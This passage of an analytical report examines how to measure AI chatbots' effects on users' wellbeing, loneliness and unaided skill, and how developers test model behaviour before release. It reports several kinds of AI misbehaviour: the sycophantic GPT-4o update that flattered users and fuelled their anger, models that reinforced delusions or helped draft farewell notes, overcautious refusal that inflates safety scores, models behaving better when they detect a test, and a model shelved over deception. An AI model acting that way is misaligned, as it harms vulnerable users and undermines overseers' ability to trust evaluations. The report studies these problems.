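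The group could not agree on an index and recommended further work on a small number of indices. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the UN's network of economists, proposes a rival headline measure.

For a decision about an AI model, a dashboard is a better starting point than an overall score, because the remedy depends on the kind of harm. An age limit might help if teenagers are becoming isolated, but it would not help office workers who are forgetting how to write. A company could not tell from an overall score which of these problems it had.

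### What happened when budgets followed the indicators

Bizikova and colleagues think it is harder to get governments to use such indicators in policy and budgets than to collect the data. The best-known attempt is New Zealand's first Wellbeing Budget, which finance minister Grant Robertson presented in 2019. He wrote in Carnegie UK's *Putting Wellbeing at the heart of government* (2019) that wellbeing analysis had shaped every stage of the budget, from setting priorities to making the final trade-offs. The budget drew on more than 60 indicators from the Living Standards Framework, according to an article by political scientist Michael Mintrom for the Milbank Memorial Fund, a US health policy foundation.

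The budget did put money into new areas, including NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, of which NZ$455 million was to give 325,000 people access to services, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *The wellbeing budget and what it means for mental health* (2019). But a government that cared about mental health might have spent the money without a wellbeing budget. *Delivering Wellbeing*, a critique by the think tank The New Zealand Initiative, found little sign of cost-benefit assessment behind the large spending items and few details of how to tell whether they had worked.

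The New Zealand Parliament made the practice a legal duty with its *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020*, which required the government to explain each year how wellbeing objectives had guided its budget decisions.

In *Wellbeing budgets and the environment* (2021), Simon Upton, the independent Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, examined environmental spending proposals in the first three wellbeing budgets for evidence that decisions had changed. When Treasury officials advised against a proposal, they almost always gave the traditional reasons for holding down spending. Upton found no sign that anyone had turned down a proposal because it might harm wellbeing. He also worried that the new approach could disadvantage environmental proposals, because their benefits are distant and hard to measure, while other departments could promise quick, countable gains.

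The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) says it is unclear whether the law's wellbeing requirements did what Parliament intended. It quotes the public policy researcher Derek Gill, who saw no "appreciable practical difference in the actual major budget decisions", apart from a few small programmes. The Treasury was not neutral, since repeal would spare it the work of a regular wellbeing report and the finance minister had asked for changes that would strengthen fiscal discipline. Its own reviewers also criticised it for not consulting the public. But Upton, who had no such stake, had reached a similar conclusion just over three years earlier.

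New Zealand's new coalition government dropped wellbeing budgets in 2024, after five of them. The law still required it to set wellbeing objectives, so it declared that its existing policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives. In March 2026 Parliament passed a repeal that ended the Treasury's duty to report on wellbeing. Finance minister Nicola Willis argued in the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing. Five weeks later, the UN expert group published its report, which cites New Zealand's wellbeing budgets as an example of how to make such measures last.

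The evidence suggests that decisions did not change, but it is not conclusive. Ortynsky, Farag and Mou (2025), in *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*, note that very few researchers have studied the policy. Their own interviews with 22 central government insiders were about why it was adopted, and more than nine in ten cited politics as a major reason.

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which is still in force, requires public bodies to set wellbeing objectives and consider long-term effects. It also created a commissioner to hold them to those duties. In 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled a planned motorway near Newport, citing its cost and the environmental damage it would cause. The commissioner had opposed the road, and supporters of the Act often count the decision as a success for the law. Cost was also a serious objection,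 so it is hard to know whether the Act changed the decision.

AI companies could easily do much the same as New Zealand's government. If a law only required them to explain how wellbeing had guided a release, a company could declare that building useful products was its wellbeing objective. New Zealand's Treasury considered a stricter rule requiring governments to state their objectives as outcomes and answer for them later, but it preferred repeal, partly because it expected future governments to amend or abolish strict rules. A rule for AI would have more effect if it specified in advance a measured result that would delay or restrict a release.

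### Could a yearly survey detect a release?

Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people in a country. Suppose that 20 per cent of them say they felt lonely for much of the previous day. Another 1,000 people would give a slightly different figure by chance. The usual margin of error, which covers the true value in about 95 per cent of samples, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) ≈ 0.025

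where p is the share who are lonely and n is the number of people in the survey. The true share is therefore probably between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent. A change from one year to the next combines the errors of two surveys, so its margin is √2 times as large, or about 3.5 percentage points. Loneliness would have to move from 20 to at least 23.5 per cent before an analyst could be reasonably confident that it had risen at all.

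Suppose that 30 per cent of adults use a new model and that it has no effect on anyone else. The average effect on those users must then be more than three times as large to produce the same national change.

| People surveyed each year | Margin in one year | Margin for a change between years | Rise in loneliness among users needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 11.7 points |
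| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.25 points | 0.35 points | 1.2 points |

In a survey of 1,000 people, the share of users who are lonely would have to rise from 20 to almost 32 per cent before the national change exceeded the margin of error. A new model that mostly replaces a similar one is very unlikely to do that much damage in a year, but a far smaller effect could still matter. If the model made one more user in every hundred lonely, the national share would rise by 0.3 points, or roughly 800,000 more lonely adults in the United States. A pollster would have to interview about 137,000 people each year to reduce the margin of error for a yearly change to 0.3 points.

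Harm to a small group is even harder to detect. A survey of 1,000 people might include 150 aged 15 to 24. For that group, the margin of error on a year-to-year change is about 9 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a serious rise in loneliness among young people.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a perfectly random sample in which everyone answers. They also don't account for delay, which the expert group puts at two to four years on average for several of its indicators. Gallup asks its loneliness question annually, but even a year is long compared with the time a model stays current. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. Both releases, and those of several rivals, could easily fall between two yearly surveys, and nobody could tell from the totals which model had caused which change.

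A larger and faster survey would still reflect the other causes of loneliness. In the year a model is released, rents might rise, a recession might put people out of work, or more employers might call their staff back to the office. Any of these could affect loneliness more than a new chatbot would. To isolate the model's effect, researchers need a comparison group, which national averages do not provide.

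A national indicator could not justify delaying a particular model, and a stable indicator would not show that the model was safe. National loneliness figures would probably look the same even if a model had harmed hundreds of thousands of people, so stable figures would be weak evidence for a company to cite in support of a release.

### What these indicators can still do

National indicators can help to decide what to test, and they make it harder for a company to pick only flattering measures. The OECD and the UN group both chose to measure subjective wellbeing, skills and social relationships, and neither had a product to defend, so a company that left one of these out of its user studies would need to explain why. National figures can also show which people to study first. If loneliness is already high among young adults in a country, a developer could recruit more of them.

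The surveys also supply questions that pollsters have asked in many countries. A company could ask its users the Gallup question about loneliness and compare their answers with those of people of the same age in the general population. But a question that works for tracking a country may be too crude to detect a small effect on a user. The expert group also acknowledges that its indicators do not fully capture mental health and that social cohesion involves more than loneliness.

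National indicators reveal slow change better than sudden change, because an analyst can combine many years of data. Ten yearly surveys of 1,000 people could detect a steady rise in loneliness of about 0.3 points a year. This evidence would come far too late to inform a decision about any one model, and it would not show that AI caused the rise. But it could lead a government to pay for proper user studies or require companies to provide them.

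Statistical offices could make this warning more useful at little cost by adding a question about AI use to the surveys that already ask about loneliness and life satisfaction. Analysts could then see whether loneliness was rising faster among heavy users than among non-users. A gap between the two groups would not prove that AI use caused harm, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. The UK set a precedent for such changes when it revised its indicators after the COVID-19 pandemic exposed inequalities in areas such as unpaid care.

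## Choosing measures of wellbeing, skill and social connection

National surveys are too coarse to detect the effects of a model release, so the evidence has to come from people who use the model. Suppose again that a company has 2,000 volunteers and wants to know whether its new, warmer chatbot is worse for them than the old one. Someone has to choose which questions the volunteers answer and which tests they take.

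A good measure is reliable. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Chance variation hides effects, so a study with a less reliable measure needs more people. If a study would need 1,000 people to detect an effect with a perfectly reliable measure, it would need about 1,000/r with a measure of reliability r. A measure used during a staged rollout must also be able to show effects within weeks.

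### Wellbeing

A typical life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer from 0 to 10. Nearly 90 per cent of OECD member states collect data on life satisfaction, so comparison figures are easy to find. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an average reliability of 0.72 for single questions of this kind, which Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan estimated from four large national studies. At that reliability, the company would need about 1,390 people instead of 1,000.

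Psychologists often prefer the Satisfaction With Life Scale, five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* reports an internal consistency of 0.88 to 0.89, meaning that a person's answers to the five statements agree closely. Using that figure as the scale's reliability would reduce the sample to about 1,140. But one of the statements is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", and a new chatbot is unlikely to change anyone's answer to that in eight weeks.

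Life satisfaction probably responds too slowly to be the main measure in a short study. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found that people's scores on the five statements correlated at 0.66 with their scores six years earlier. Life satisfaction also didn't change significantly when Allcott and colleagues paid people to use less social media. An unchanged score after eight weeks would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

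Mood changes much faster. Researchers can send a prompt to someone's phone at random times and ask "How are you feeling right now?", with answers from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). One answer is a poor guide to a person's usual mood, but an average of many is a good one. If one answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, twenty answers give 6/6.7, or about 0.9.

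The alternative is to ask people to recall their feelings. A large German panel survey asks how often they have felt angry, worried, happy or sad in the past four weeks. When researchers repeated these questions four to seven weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54, according to *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany*. That instability reflects both measurement error and real changes in mood.

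A developer should send at least some of its mood prompts outside the chatbot, because prompts sent only inside it would reach people only while they were using the product. Even well-timed mood prompts would not reveal that the widower had stopped calling his brother.

Flourishing scales cover more of life. Tyler VanderWeele's scale, developed at Harvard, has twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, purpose, character, relationships and financial security. For example, people rate the statement "I am content with my friendships and relationships" from 0 to 10. The internal consistency of the full set is usually above 0.8. But an average, like a single national index, can hide the effect that matters. If a chatbot lowered both relationship scores by 0.6 points and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 0.1. Assessors should therefore report each of the six areas separately.

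A shorter option is the core module in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which covers life satisfaction, mood and eudaimonia (the sense that one's life has meaning or worth). The OECD has cut this module to three measures, so it would add less than a minute to a user survey.

### Social connection

The most practical loneliness measure is a three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. It asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, and they answer "hardly ever", "some of the time" or "often". *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (2004), by Mary Elizabeth Hughes and colleagues, reported an internal consistency of 0.72. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who would be embarrassed to say they are lonely. The answers could plausibly change within a few weeks.

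In a study of chatbots, the scale could miss a loss of human contact. A user who spends every evening with a chatbot may no longer feel a lack of companionship, so his score would improve even if he had stopped seeing his friends. Adding "from other people" to the question about companionship would help, but the assessor could not then compare the answers directly with those from earlier surveys.

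Counts of contacts avoid this problem. The European Social Survey asks "how often do you meet socially with friends, relatives or work colleagues?", with answers from "never" to "every day". For a short study, it would be better to ask how many meetings and calls people had in the past seven days, which they can remember more accurately than their usual habits. Researchers can also have people list what they did yesterday, hour by hour, and who was with them. This shows whether time with the chatbot replaced time with friends or only time watching television.

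These counts can change within a week of someone getting a new chatbot. Their reliability depends on how many days they cover, so there is no standard figure for it. A single diary day might be someone's birthday, so each person should fill in several. Counts also leave out the quality of a relationship, so two tense family dinners count for more than one long call with a close friend. In *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025) looked for survey questions that would capture this quality better, and found limited evidence that most of them are reliable or valid.

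A company should therefore use the loneliness scale together with a count of the user's contacts with other people. If loneliness falls and contact rises, the chatbot is probably helping. If both fall, the chatbot may be taking the place of friends, and whether that is harmful depends partly on what the user wants.

### Skill

People have to take a test of skill without help from AI. Suppose students who practise algebra with a chatbot get 85 per cent of the practice problems right, while students who practise with a textbook get 60 per cent. On a test without help, the chatbot group might score 50 per cent and the textbook group 58 per cent. The chatbot group's practice scores showed how well the students and the chatbot did together, and the chatbot may have supplied most of the answers.

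The test should also come after a delay, because how people learn affects how quickly they forget. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students read a short passage four times, and others read it once and then practise recalling it three times. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage remembered 83 per cent of it, against 71 per cent for those who had practised recall. A week later, the figures were 40 and 61 per cent. Testing only on the first day would have made rereading look like the better method. A chatbot that explains everything clearly could produce the same pattern, because reading a good explanation is easier than working out the answer.

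To test writing, a study might give participants 25 minutes to write a letter, without AI, asking a landlord to return a deposit. Participants should do a similar task before they receive the chatbot, because people who already write badly may use it most. The topic should change each time so that nobody can reuse an earlier answer. Long standardised tests often reach a reliability of 0.9, but a single essay marked by one person is much less reliable. Setting several short tasks would help, as would using two markers who don't know which chatbot each participant used.

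Someone also has to supervise the test. Participants at home could ask a chatbot for help, and those who had come to depend on it would be the most tempted, so cheating would hide the loss of skill that the company was trying to measure.

New learning can show up within weeks, but the loss of an established skill is likely to take longer. An accountant who has written reports for twenty years will not forget how to do it in two months. An unaided test also leaves out what people gain from using the AI. Many people are worse at long division than their grandparents were and lose little by it. The company should also test people with the AI, and include some tasks in which the AI's answer contains a deliberate mistake, to check whether people have kept the part of the skill that matters most when the AI is wrong, which is the ability to spot the mistake.

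### Can happiness scales rank two groups?

Nobody can check whether a person who rates their happiness as 7 is correct, as they could check an answer to an algebra problem. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such ratings cannot even show which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions.

Suppose 100 users of each chatbot say how happy they are.

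| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 25 | 45 | 30 | 2.05 | **2.35** |
| New chatbot | 10 | 70 | 20 | **2.10** | 2.30 |

Users of the new chatbot are happier on average if the steps between the answers are equal, but users of the old one are happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as large as the step below it. Researchers cannot tell from the answers how large the steps are.

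More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. Economists often assume that the happiness behind the answers follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But one could equally well measure happiness on a stretched scale, on which a level h becomes exp(ch) for some positive number c. The group's average is then

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The spread of happiness now affects the average. If group A has the higher mean but group B has the wider spread, B overtakes A once c is greater than 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²). If B has the narrower spread, compressing the top of the scale can reverse the order. The ranking is certain to hold only if the two spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible.

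Medical Xpress (2019) reported that Lang would prefer governments to look at indicators such as suicide, longevity and illness. These are of little use for deciding whether to release a model, though they may suit a country. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a company that followed 2,000 users for eight weeks would most likely record no suicides among users of either chatbot.

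One reply is that people's answers predict what they do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. People who gave a low score to their home, relationship, job or health were more likely to move, separate, quit or go to hospital by the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, the score predicted the event better than income, education, marital status and other such facts combined, though often by a small margin. The probability of leaving also fell by a fairly similar amount with each extra point, as one would expect if the steps between scores were about equal.

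In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues object that a number can predict something without measuring it. The number of Beach Boys records a person has bought probably predicts arthritis, because fans of the band tend to be old, but it doesn't measure health. The comparison is a little unfair to Kaiser and Oswald, who also compared people with themselves in other years, which rules out fixed traits such as year of birth as the explanation. Still, Kaiser and Oswald's evidence does not prove that the steps are equal. It also concerns satisfaction with particular parts of life, so it is weaker evidence about satisfaction with life as a whole.

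Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked people directly. More than 1,100 Americans and Britons rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The researchers summarised each person's answer as

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation of the gaps)

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average C was about 0.17, and roughly a third of participants said they had meant the gaps to be equal. In the chatbot example, the ranking reverses once the upper gap is more than 1.5 times the lower one, which corresponds to a C of 0.2. The new chatbot would therefore stay narrowly ahead under typical use of the scale.

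Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. Some relabelling of the scale could change the sign of about 60 per cent of them, but only about 25 per cent if C stayed within the plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20. Almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level could be reversed within that range. Caspar Kaiser has co-written much of the defence of these scales, so it would be good for other researchers to repeat the slider experiment. Even so, this is the best evidence on how much the objection matters in practice, and it suggests that a clear difference between two chatbots would usually be real.

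Comparisons of size are less reliable. Estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment varied substantially even with plausible values of C. This is a problem for WELLBYs, which count a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8. If a measured fall in life satisfaction is large and well measured, a company can be fairly confident that satisfaction fell, but much less confident about how much money would outweigh the fall.

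The company can also take some easy precautions. It can report the share of users who give each answer as well as the average. If the new chatbot's users are less likely to answer at or below each point short of the top of the scale, no relabelling that keeps the answers in order can reverse the ranking. The company could also record how long people take to answer. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) shows that response times help indicate how strongly people feel, since people decide faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers.

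### IEEE 7010, a standard that few seem to use

A company that wants a ready-made procedure can turn to IEEE 7010-2020. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued it in May 2020 as a "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do but not what they must do. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who helped to write it, describe five activities:

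1. The organisation works out whom its AI system could affect and how, and interviews users and others.
2. It chooses indicators of wellbeing and puts them on a dashboard, with a reason for each.
3. It collects data before people use the system and again over time, including from similar people who don't use it.
4. It analyses the changes and improves the system.
5. It repeats the process and refines the indicators.

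The indicators come from twelve domains: affect (mood), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. Loneliness would probably fit under community and unaided skill under education, but an organisation chooses its own indicators and could leave both out.

The advice to compare users with similar non-users is good, although the two groups may still differ in other ways. The larger problem for release decisions is that the procedure sets no level of harm at which a company should delay or withdraw a product.

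There is little evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7010. Schiff and colleagues knew of no case studies in 2020. In May 2026 the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still listed none, though it relies on companies to submit them, and they may not do so. Havrda and Rakova (2020) proposed an extended version in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, but illustrated it with an imaginary company that makes an AI assistant for parents. By contrast, IEEE has published an account of how msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, applied a related standard on ethical design. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since anyone can read IEEE 7010 for free.

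Academic research offers few examples to copy. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and wellbeing published up to the end of 2024. More than half were conceptual, and very few dealt with people's feelings or cognitive abilities.

### A shortlist

For a staged rollout, the most useful combination is probably repeated mood questions, the three loneliness questions, a count of social contacts and a delayed test of unaided skill. Before release, a company can run only short trials with volunteers, which limits it to measures that can change within hours or days.

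| Measure | Before release | Staged rollout | Years later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, one question | No | Yes, as a secondary measure | Yes | Responds slowly |
| Momentary mood, many prompts | Yes | Yes | No | Can improve while friendships fade |
| Flourishing scale, each part separately | No | No | Yes | The average hides specific harms |
| Three-question loneliness scale | No | Yes | Yes | Users may count the chatbot as company |
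| Social contacts and time diary | No | Yes | Yes | Leaves out the quality of relationships |
| Unaided skill test, same day | Yes | Yes | No | Can favour methods people soon forget |
| Unaided skill test, after a delay | No | Yes, for new learning | Yes, for established skills | Needs supervision |

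## Testing how a model treats users, before release and in live conversations

Using loneliness questions and skill tests requires people who have used a model for weeks, and hardly anyone has done so before its release. Companies therefore mostly test how the model replies to users and check whether a small group of customers likes it. In April 2025 OpenAI did both and still released a model it had to withdraw within days.

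### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people whatever they told it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release. Its staff scored the model's answers to fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding and personality, among other things. They tested its safety, mostly against deliberate misuse. Experienced testers talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, staff looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they used the model.

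The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance but did not yet use their work in release decisions. It gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' concerns and released the new version.

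The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of user ratings that OpenAI had used to train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. In training, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

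By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a release for faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality. It said it would block one based on imperfect measures or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

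### How a behaviour test works

A modern behaviour test for emotional reliance might go as follows:

1. Staff write a scenario. A 24-year-old has moved to a new city, talks to the chatbot every night and has begun turning down invitations from colleagues.
2. A second AI model plays this person, working from a description of their circumstances and way of talking.
3. The chatbot replies, the simulated user responds to that reply, and the conversation continues for perhaps twenty exchanges.
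4. Experts write a rubric, which defines good and bad replies. Encouraging the user to accept an invitation might count as good, and claiming to understand them better than their colleagues do might count as bad.
5. A third AI model, the grader, applies the rubric to the chatbot's replies.
6. Clinicians judge a sample of the same replies, so that staff can see how often the grader agrees with them.

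In simpler tests, the developer gives the model a prewritten conversation instead of a simulated user and scores only the model's final reply. In the tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the conversation changes in response to the model's replies, and the grader scores each one. OpenAI considers this more rigorous because some problems emerge only over a long exchange.

The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, which can make failures look rarer than they are for users. Suppose 97 per cent of replies comply and each conversation has twenty of them. If failures occurred independently, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply would be

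1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share would be lower. But a user who has one very bad exchange with a chatbot may not care that the other nineteen were fine.

The check against clinicians is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

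κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of replies on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74 per cent of replies. If each of them calls half the replies undesirable, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.48. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, pₑ is 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.19. An automated grader may apply a rubric very consistently, but it cannot settle what a good reply is when clinicians themselves disagree about a quarter of the time.

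### What OpenAI's wellbeing tests have found

OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental distress in October 2025 and added them to the standard set it runs before releases, alongside its older tests for suicide and self-harm. Its definition of emotional reliance covers people who show signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The emotional reliance test is the closest of these to a test of social connection.

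OpenAI assessed that month's update to ChatGPT's default model in three ways.

| | Emotional reliance | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that complied, according to the automated grader | 50% before, 97% after | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | 42% | 39% | 52% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use | 80% | 65% | 65% |

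Bad replies about emotional reliance fell from 50 to 3 in every hundred, according to the automated grader. Clinicians found a much smaller improvement, partly because they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the previous version of GPT-5. But OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. That is legitimate if the guides are right, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of good judgement in situations the guides do not cover.

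According to the latest cards, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September 2026, did about as well as their predecessors, and OpenAI found no statistically significant differences.

The range of tests is also growing. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, whereas OpenAI says most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's October cards include the new test for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)) and for GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

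None of these tests covers skill. A developer could write a similar test for it, with a simulated student who asks for the answer to a homework problem and a rubric that rewards hints over finished solutions. The test would also need adult cases, because an accountant with a deadline usually just wants the answer.

### Whether a bad score stops a release

Less than three weeks after OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard test, two new models did worse on it than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 94.5 per cent, down from 98.6, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which spends longer reasoning before it answers, scored 78.5, down from 81.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes both changes as slight regressions, but Instant's rate of bad replies to the test's hard cases rose almost fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. Instant also did worse than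 its predecessor on mental health.

OpenAI released both models and promised to investigate. It pointed out that Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. This is a weak defence, because a series of small declines could undo most of an improvement without any one of them looking serious.

Evidence from live use gave OpenAI another reason to go ahead. During A/B tests, it estimated how often each model gave undesired replies to real users. Instant again looked worse on emotional reliance, though the evidence was weak. Thinking looked better than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence, even though it had done worse in the pre-release test. The pre-release conversations are close to a worst case, and many contain bad replies from older models, whereas the live estimates cover what people actually write. Blocking Thinking on its test score alone would have held back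 a model that seems to have treated real users better.

| OpenAI's test | What the company has said or done | Role in a release, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra | Calls them "blocking" for wide use by its own staff | Can block internal use |
| Emotional reliance and mental health | Runs them as standard, but released GPT-5.1 with lower scores | Informs |
| Tests for users under 18 | Released GPT-6 Luna with a lower self-harm score, though the fall was not statistically significant | Informs |
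| Live measurements during A/B tests | Treats them as an early signal and continues them after release | Informs |

OpenAI acted on its 2025 promise, at least for deception, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. No model is publicly known to have been shelved over emotional reliance. A low enough score might stop a release, but outsiders cannot tell how low that is.

### Independent tests

Outside organisations can compare companies, and they have less reason than the companies to choose tests that make the models look good. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. It covered 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers, including Chinese ones.

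The researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and generated more than 50,000 conversations, an average of about four for each pairing of a user with a model. Automated judges then scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Clinicians understand well how half of these behaviours affect people in crisis. The other half are less clear-cut, such as helping with a short story that may be about the user's own suicide.

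The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed or assisted suicide, and these models connected users with human support more often than the older ones did. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes to relatives.

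The comparison with older models is limited because Transluce could access them only through the developer interface. They may have behaved differently in the consumer apps, which have extra safeguards. Transluce obtained special access to test current models both ways, and the apps were generally no safer than the developer interface, apart from showing banners that direct people to crisis services.

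OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which made the simulated users more realistic. An evaluator that depends on companies for access could hesitate to offend them. Transluce has published its transcripts, its scores and the template for its legal agreements, so other researchers can at least check its judgements.

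Another independent assessment was much more critical. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents about dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, testers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, but no alert arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

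The testers also looked for language that keeps teenagers talking. The teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots often use to do this, but it still invited users to stay in the chat, even during a crisis. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026).

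This is compatible with GPT-6 Astra scoring better than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18. Common Sense Media compared a whole product, including parental alerts, with a fixed standard, which a product can fail to meet even if its model has improved. OpenAI's comparison can help to decide whether to replace the old model, but not whether to offer a chatbot to teenagers at all.

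### How a good score can mislead

The same model can score differently when the test changes. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 51 per cent on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October card and 69 per cent in its November card. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. Readers should therefore compare models only within a single card, where the test is the same for all of them.

A model can also score well by being too cautious. A chatbot that told every sad user to ring a helpline would rarely break a rule about suicide, but it wouldn't help someone who was upset about an argument with their sister. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Luna's resistance to jailbreaks may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A test of emotional reliance therefore needs to include some users who chat with the model every day and have plenty of friends, and the model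 should lose points if it lectures them about loneliness.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI checked for such awareness when it replayed its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.8 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.75 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Sol with its predecessor after excluding every task in which any of three models had shown such awareness. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, almost the same as the 36 per cent reduction on the full set. Developers could run the same check on wellbeing tests, though it would miss any awareness that a model did not write down.

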